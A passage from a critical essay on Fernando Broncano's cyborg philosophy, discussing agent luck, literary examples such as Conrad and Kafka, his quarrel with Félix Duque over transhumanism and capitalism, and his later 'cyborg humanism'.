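Chapter 5 concerns people for whom this capacity is not enough. Its main idea is "agent luck" (*fortuna agente*), which Pinto Freyre traces to the "moral luck" of the British philosopher Bernard Williams. *Azar y ética* recounts that in 1976 Williams and Thomas Nagel presented papers on how luck challenges the Kantian view that people deserve blame or credit only for what they control. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to work in the tropics. The painter can justify his decision afterwards only if he succeeds, which he cannot know when he leaves. *Azar y ética* argues that holding people responsible does not exclude luck and even presupposes an "impure" agency in which luck is central.

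Williams's painter is already an agent with a project, and luck determines how the project turns out. Broncano's agent luck comes in earlier, since whether someone gets to be an agent at all depends on circumstances.

In Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*, the sailor Marlow travels up an African river to fetch Kurtz, the most successful ivory agent of a trading company. Behind the evil that this orderly society produces, Pinto Freyre sees a failure of agency to reckon with other people. He attributes the evil to Marlow, though Kurtz is the one who commits it. Chacón cites the novel for a different purpose, to explain why zombies now fill popular culture. Zombies, like the "savages" whom Kurtz wants killed, are fair game for violence. (Chacón makes him a colonel, a rank that he holds only in the film *Apocalypse Now*.)

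"Luck" is a strange word for what happens to Kurtz and his employers. The Europeans in the novel lose the chance to act well, but they also take away the Africans' freedom and often their lives. Describing both losses as failures of agency obscures what the Europeans did to the Africans. Durán Allimant makes a similar complaint, that Broncano leaves out who had power over whom.

Kafka fits the idea much better. In *The Trial*, warders arrest Josef K. one morning, and nobody ever tells him the charge. In *The Castle*, a land surveyor arrives in a village to take up a post, and the officials neither confirm it nor clearly send him away. Pinto Freyre emphasises that the bureaucracy also sorts identities, treating those that suit it as innocent and everyone else as guilty simply of existing, as frontier beings are. The surveyor also closely resembles the abandoned Galatea, because he can be a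 surveyor there only if the officials recognise him as one, and they repeatedly do so only in part.

A novel can show in detail what losing agency would consist of and how it would seem to the person losing it, which is what Broncano needs to make the concept clear. It cannot show that real bureaucracies have this effect. The 2013 book adds evidence from psychology. Pinto Freyre lists Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, Leon Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's research on biases in judgement. These suggest that people control themselves less than they believe. Broncano takes all of this to show that agency is limited, but does not conclude that the idea of a subject has failed.

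The chapter's title, "Not being able (to come) to be", also exposes a weakness in the epilogue's definition of melancholy. The definition applies equally to an engineer who sometimes wishes she had become a pianist and to Josef K. But the engineer made a choice, whereas a court took K.'s possibilities from him. He has a grievance, and calling his state a form of knowledge does not address it. Broncano's description of the frontier as a place of resistance suits K.'s case better than melancholy does.

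### How much of this is science fiction

Very little of Broncano's material is science fiction. *A.I.* is the only science-fiction film with a clear part in the argument, and it takes up about a page. In a footnote, Broncano says that future changes to people's physical appearance belong only to science fiction so far, though he counts them among the sources of more serious fears. His other material is a church carving, a classical myth, Shaw, Kipling, Conrad and Kafka.

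Accounts of the book often mention *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *RoboCop*, but these references may come more from its readers than from Broncano. Pinto Freyre uses RoboCop as his own illustration of how people ordinarily imagine a cyborg. Chacón mentions him as a figure of the 1980s, in contrast to today's zombies. Lozano chooses him and the heroine of *Ghost in the Shell*. None of them cites a page of the book for any of these films. If Broncano does name them, the likeliest place is around page 42, where he speaks of new "figures or metaphors" meant to ease the damage done by the split between natural and artificial, in a line Lozano quotes.

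The cyborgs of popular science fiction would have served Broncano badly as examples. Lozano points out that they do have an origin story, usually a fatal one. Criminals murder the policeman who becomes RoboCop, and the heroine of *Ghost in the Shell* gets her artificial body after a plane crash. The hero of the video game *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* complains that he did not choose what he has become. Each of them had an ordinary human life first, so their nostalgia has an obvious object. Broncano's thesis is that no human ever had such a life. The robot boy suits this thesis because he was always a robot, and he misses his mother rather than an earlier human life.

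Lozano also doubts that the gentler cyborg of Haraway and Broncano has much influence on how the public imagines cyborgs. He reports that an image search for "cyborg" returns countless heavily armed, muscular men rather than the woman at a keyboard whom Lynn Randolph painted in 1989 after reading Haraway's manifesto.

Broncano paid more attention to invented creatures in his later work. *De Prometeo a Frankenstein* (Broncano and Hernández de la Fuente, 2012) collects essays on automata and cyborgs, with chapters on Frankenstein, robotic art and Calderón's play about the statue of Prometheus. Broncano's article of the same year compares cyborgs to the characters of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, who drag a cart through the ruins of their world.

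## The quarrel with Félix Duque: transhumanism, capitalism and the book's reception

### Neither human nor posthuman

Broncano objects to the word "human" because of its history. In the passage Pinto Freyre quotes (pp. 25–26), Broncano describes humans as the beings who said that all men are rational and all men are mortal, and who made war on barbarians in the name of these abstract men. He also writes that cyborgs "are no longer human" (p. 25). This contradicts his thesis that all humans are cyborgs, unless "human" means the exclusive category in the quotation and the species in the thesis.

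Broncano could dislike the word and still welcome changes to human bodies, since his theory gives him no general reason to oppose them. If prostheses have always created new functions, and there is no natural standard for what a body should do, then a brain implant is not wrong merely because it adds something. He doesn't condemn the techniques themselves but worries about the politics. In the footnote that warns of hidden eugenics, he adds that eugenic policies never aimed to make a group better, despite the name. He says they preserved an imaginary identity against races that their supporters considered inferior. In the same footnote he calls universal vaccination a conquest of the 1960s, and treats tattoos and cosmetic surgery as new forms of an old habit of altering one's appearance.

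Pinto Freyre finds no explicit rejection of transhumanism in Broncano, and cites a video that Herder released in 2010. He wants to show that Broncano's ideas need not lead to a "critical acceptance" of transhumanism in its cybernetic and biomedical forms. By 2012 Broncano was certainly critical. His cyborg does not aspire to immortality or perfection, and he compares optimism about new technologies to a melancholic taking a stimulant to seem cheerful. These views rule out the most ambitious transhumanist goals, but not a longer life or a better memory.

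### Hatred of the body

Félix Duque, a Hegel specialist and now emeritus professor at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, attacked the enthusiasm for cyborgs in a 2003 essay, "De cyborgs, superhombres y otras exageraciones" ("On Cyborgs, Supermen and Other Exaggerations"), which Durán Allimant quotes at length. Duque's main targets are two artists who work on their own bodies. Stelarc, an Australian, has performed with a mechanical third hand and had an artificial ear implanted in his arm. He declares the body "obsolete" because it tires quickly, survives only minutes without oxygen and cannot cope with all the information humans have accumulated. In 1990 the French artist Orlan began a series of performances in which surgeons gave her the forehead of the Mona Lisa and the chin of Botticelli's Venus.

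Duque thinks these artists hate the bodies they seem to celebrate. He calls them gnostics, after the ancient religious movements that despised the flesh, and "hyper-Cartesian", because they treat the body as passive material for a separate mind to shape. Durán Allimant applies this criticism to Stelarc. Stelarc says that physiology determines our ideas, which seems to contradict dualism, but he also describes the body as an object to design. An object is obsolete only for someone whose wishes it fails to satisfy, and Durán Allimant concludes that this someone must be a mind that imagines itself without a body.

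The conclusion is too strong, because a person can find her eyes inadequate and buy spectacles without being a dualist. Duque has a better case against the idea that the body will accept any design, and Stelarc's career supports him. The third arm was too heavy to wear outside performances, and the ear implanted in his arm became infected.

Duque's criticism of Orlan is weaker. He says she wants to become the sum of conventional, male-approved beauty, like women who suffer because they don't look enough like Barbie. Durán Allimant replies that Orlan borrowed those features to criticise the standards that men impose on women. But he also finds some dualism in her wish to make her face match an inner image of herself.

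In a passage from *Del cuerpo crucificado a los cuerpos posthumanos* that Durán Allimant quotes, Duque (2007) argues that people who think of the body as clothing will not put up with clothing that hurts. They will want a painless replacement, and the machine is the prime example of a painless instrument. Duque follows Hegel in thinking that great deeds come from deep suffering. His view of pain is close to Broncano's, because Broncano insists that prostheses are uncomfortable and never imagines the cyborg's body as a painless suit.

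### Laboratories and promises

Broncano answers Duque in his first chapter, in the section on the suspicion of cyborgs. He calls Duque's essay "rather disdainful" and complains that Duque has turned one provocative claim of Stelarc's into an accusation against every form of culture that takes an interest in cyborgs. But his own reply is also disdainful. Duque had cited anorexia as a case of hatred for the body, and Broncano casts him as a champion of plenty in the manner of Balzac, a moderate intellectual's version of Nietzsche's superman. Durán Allimant rightly treats this as an ad hominem attack.

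On page 35, Broncano admits that some leading roboticists have made intemperate statements in their popular books, but he denies that their research abandoned the body. Robotics laboratories, he says, had made explicit how information processing and the body depend on each other. He concludes that neither the human body nor the human mind is obsolete.

That was a claim about the robotics of 2009. Language models have since learned to write and reason without a body, so laboratory results from that time cannot establish what thinking in general requires. Broncano needs only the narrower claim that human thought depends on human bodies, which no success with machines refutes. His argument can clear engineers of Duque's accusation, but it has no bearing on whether Stelarc despises his body.

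Durán Allimant defends Duque by shifting the question to what engineers promise. He thinks their promises about their work matter more to society than their private beliefs or what they do in the laboratory, because the promises attract the funding. His example is the American space industry after the boom of the 1960s. It supports him only in part, since that boom was funded as much because of rivalry with the Soviet Union as because of any promise. He adds that engineers may take the body seriously only because present technology forces them to.

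Still, this is a good reply to Broncano's contrast between serious research and loose talk, because the contrast matters less if the loose talk attracts funding for the research. But Durán Allimant's point applies to people who promise to overcome ageing and suffering, as the signatories of the *Transhumanist Declaration* do, and Broncano makes no such promise. To extend the criticism to him, Duque would have to show that a philosopher who calls everyone a cyborg makes those promises more believable.

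### Does capital plan?

The second accusation, as Broncano reports it, is that the logic of capital has reached the essence of the human and is turning people into cyborgs, products that will become obsolete in successive waves of consumption. To these critics, a philosopher who accepts the cyborg as a category has therefore surrendered to the market.

Broncano replies with a dilemma on page 34. If capital plans, some agent must do the planning, and that agent is a cyborg too. If it doesn't, the critics are treating capital as an autonomous force, "natural" in the old sense that opposes nature to convention and the collective will. This places the market beyond politics, even though the critics want to protect humans from it.

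The first half of the dilemma is correct but does little to weaken the critics' case. If a company designs a hearing aid to fail after five years, its customers have a grievance even though they and the company's directors are all cyborgs in Broncano's sense.

The second half leaves out processes that consist entirely of human actions but that nobody plans. In a bank run, depositors try to save their own money without intending the bank to fail. The run depends on what people believe about one another, so it is not a natural force, and a government can prevent it by insuring deposits. Obsolescence can arise in the same way if each telephone maker brings out a new model every year for fear that its rivals will. Telephones then go out of date quickly, although no one decided that they should. A critic can therefore say that capitalism shapes people's prostheses without imagining a master planner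 or giving up on politics.

Broncano's 2012 article leaves room for such processes. Alongside human autonomy, it lists the "vicarious autonomy" of the things humans produce and the autonomy of norms and institutions. He also uses Marx's idea of commodity fetishism, in which relations between people appear as relations between things. He writes that people today see their age as if things dealt with one another under a technical and economic determinism. This is a better reply to the critics than the dilemma, because it explains why a process that people keep going can seem inevitable to them.

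Duque's current view also fits between the two halves. In a 2026 interview in Revista Ciencias Sociales' *Filosofía y sociedad*, he describes machinery that has become relatively autonomous, learns and in some way reproduces itself. It does not depend entirely on whoever controls it, which he thinks Hegel saw more clearly than Marx. But he also thinks people can resist it from inside, so he does not regard it as a force of nature.

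The dilemma works best against technological determinists, who believe that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. Durán Allimant thinks Broncano had them in mind, and names Martin Heidegger, Hans Jonas and Jacques Ellul as examples.

### What still divides them

Duque and Broncano agree more than their tone suggests. In *Filosofía de la técnica de la naturaleza* ("Philosophy of the Technique of Nature", 1986), Duque had already denied that any line separates nature from culture. He argued that societies regard what they inherit from an earlier stage of technique as natural once they forget that somebody invented it. He held that hunting, as a technical activity, created humans and nature together. He still holds this view in the Revista Ciencias Sociales interview, saying that we can speak of humans emerging only once we find worked remains, such as a carved stone.

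That is very nearly Broncano's main thesis. Durán Allimant prefers Duque's version because it includes the history of power that he finds missing from Broncano's. So Duque and Broncano agree that technique made humans what they are, but differ over whether "cyborg" is a good name for the result.

Félix Duque describes the cyborg as an automaton that does not program itself and cannot freely set its own ends. In a 2002 book, he wrote that such a being could live in a house but not dwell in a home. "Dwelling" is Heidegger's term for belonging somewhere and opening paths from there. Duque therefore takes the cyborg's rootlessness to show that it is not human. According to Durán Allimant, Broncano sees rootlessness as a kind of virtue, because people without roots escape fixed categories.

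Duque and Broncano disagree partly because they use "cyborg" differently. Duque means a programmed body, while Broncano means a person with shoes and a language. "Virtue" also makes Broncano sound more cheerful than he is, since he traces the cyborgs' melancholy to the same rootlessness. The rest of the disagreement depends on which people one has in mind. A woman who leaves a village where everyone had decided what she could be may gain from losing her place in it. A family that soldiers drive out of the same village gains nothing, and Duque's language of home describes their loss better.

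Broncano and Duque also disagree about how far people can control technology. Broncano trusts engineers and citizens to steer it together. Duque holds that something in nature always remains "unavailable" and resists every plan, so humans and technique only rarely work well together. Durán Allimant shares this scepticism, but he objects that Duque never explains who decides when the two are working well, or what anyone should do. He also thinks Duque was wrong to predict that few people would want radical changes to their bodies, and cites cosmetic surgery, fertility treatment, doping in sport and the illegal trade in organs.

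Duque's doubts count against complete control, which Broncano's argument doesn't require. A city can ban lead pipes, for example, without mastering nature. Broncano has a bigger problem with the unplanned processes that his dilemma leaves out. Citizens and engineers may agree on a policy and still be unable to carry it out because firms in other countries compete under different rules.

In a 2026 interview, Duque sounds less hostile to the cyborg than he did in 2003. He says he encouraged his two granddaughters to study biotechnology and microbiology. Talking about his own old age, he mentions dentures and artificial knees and says that such prostheses already run through all of us, in a way. He now fears that technology, which used to mediate between humans and nature, is replacing both. His remedy, which he calls "perforation", is to revive older ways of living with nature from within technological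 society and to stay in touch with illness, death and the animal body. Like Broncano, he rejects reactionary nostalgia.

### Zombies and broken apes

Other readers have mostly used the book for their own purposes. Chacón draws on it and *Sujetos en la niebla* in a short essay on popular culture. He pairs the cyborg, a bundle of prostheses, with the zombie, which is what would be left of a human being without any culture. He argues that zombie stories are about our own broken ties, distrust, weapons and consumption.

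Chacón also attributes to Broncano a criticism of capitalism that falls outside the dilemma. On this account, global capitalism first profited from people's bodies at work, then from their leisure, and now from their attention. Screens have become a central part of the extended mind, so whoever controls them has some control over how people imagine their lives. This is one answer to the charge of surrender, because if screens are part of a person's mind, a company that manipulates them is manipulating her mind as well as selling her a product. However, Chacón mixes his own views with Broncano's and gives no page reference for the argument.

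Pinto Freyre gives the book an ecological reading. He says he does not aim to be entirely faithful to Broncano and wants to read him in light of Jorge Riechmann, who calls humans "broken apes". It is odd of Broncano to call an opponent of transhumanism a melancholy cyborg, but the word "cyborg" in its broad sense fits everyone, and Riechmann depends on writing as much as Broncano does.

Pinto Freyre adds that humans depend on other people and on ecosystems, as well as on artefacts. Both additions follow easily from Broncano's premises, since a wheelchair, for example, needs people to make it and materials from the natural world. Pinto Freyre also wants limits. He recalls the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to work and cannot stop it, and says that artefacts closed off other possibilities of action in this way in the twentieth century. Broncano's theory can describe this, because a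 prosthesis that changes the space of possibilities may also shrink it. For example, a city built for cars leaves fewer places where a child can walk alone. But the theory does not specify which possibilities are worth keeping, and Riechmann has to supply that judgement.

Pinto Freyre's solution is for frontier beings to design the new artefacts, because existing ones have harmed them most. People harmed by a technology know things about it that its designers may have missed. That is a reason to include them in the design, but it does not give them the engineering skills to do it themselves. Broncano's own 2006 proposal, in which experts and citizens have to understand each other, is more plausible.

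### Cyborg humanism

Broncano himself changed the book's vocabulary more than anyone else did. In 2009 he had mocked "posthuman" as a New Age label, but three years later he wrote that the human condition "was always posthuman". He had also distrusted the word "humanism", but he came to call his position "cyborg humanism", which is the title of his 2012 article and of a chapter in his collection with Hernández de la Fuente.

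The article is a manifesto for the humanities. Broncano argues that the old humanists accepted a split between an objective culture of science and a subjective culture of letters, and made themselves guardians of the second. He rejects the split because all culture exists in artefacts. Football could not exist without the ball, he says, so the ball is more than an instrument that players happen to use. He compares a scholar who studies culture only through ideas to a coach who teaches football using cards with the word "ball" on them.

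He also attacks the ideal of the competitor. In his view, modern societies organise the economy, politics, science and art as games, and treat life as a race recorded in the curriculum vitae. His cyborg builds with whatever is at hand, as homeless people do, rather than competing. Its body and mind are themselves made of history's leftovers. This criticism of competition gives Broncano a reason he lacked in 2009 to distrust some forms of enhancement. A drug that people take only to outperform one another, for example, would tie them more closely to the game. His cyborg also suggests a different attitude to obsolescence from Stelarc's, because someone who lives by recycling does not throw a thing away when a newer one appears.

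Broncano can call this humanism, despite what he had written about the word "human", because he refuses to define the human being. He wants to keep the place of the subject empty for people who are absent but could and should be there. This excludes nobody in advance, but it also gives little help with particular decisions, such as whether parents may edit the genes of a future child.

In 2025 Alarcón Medina reached a different conclusion about the vocabulary, arguing that if being human has always meant being a cyborg, the "post" in "posthumanism" is largely redundant and makes sense only against a narrow modern definition of the human. He drew on cybernetics, the biology of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and the work of Andy Clark. His bibliography does not include Broncano, who had published the same premise in Spanish sixteen years earlier.
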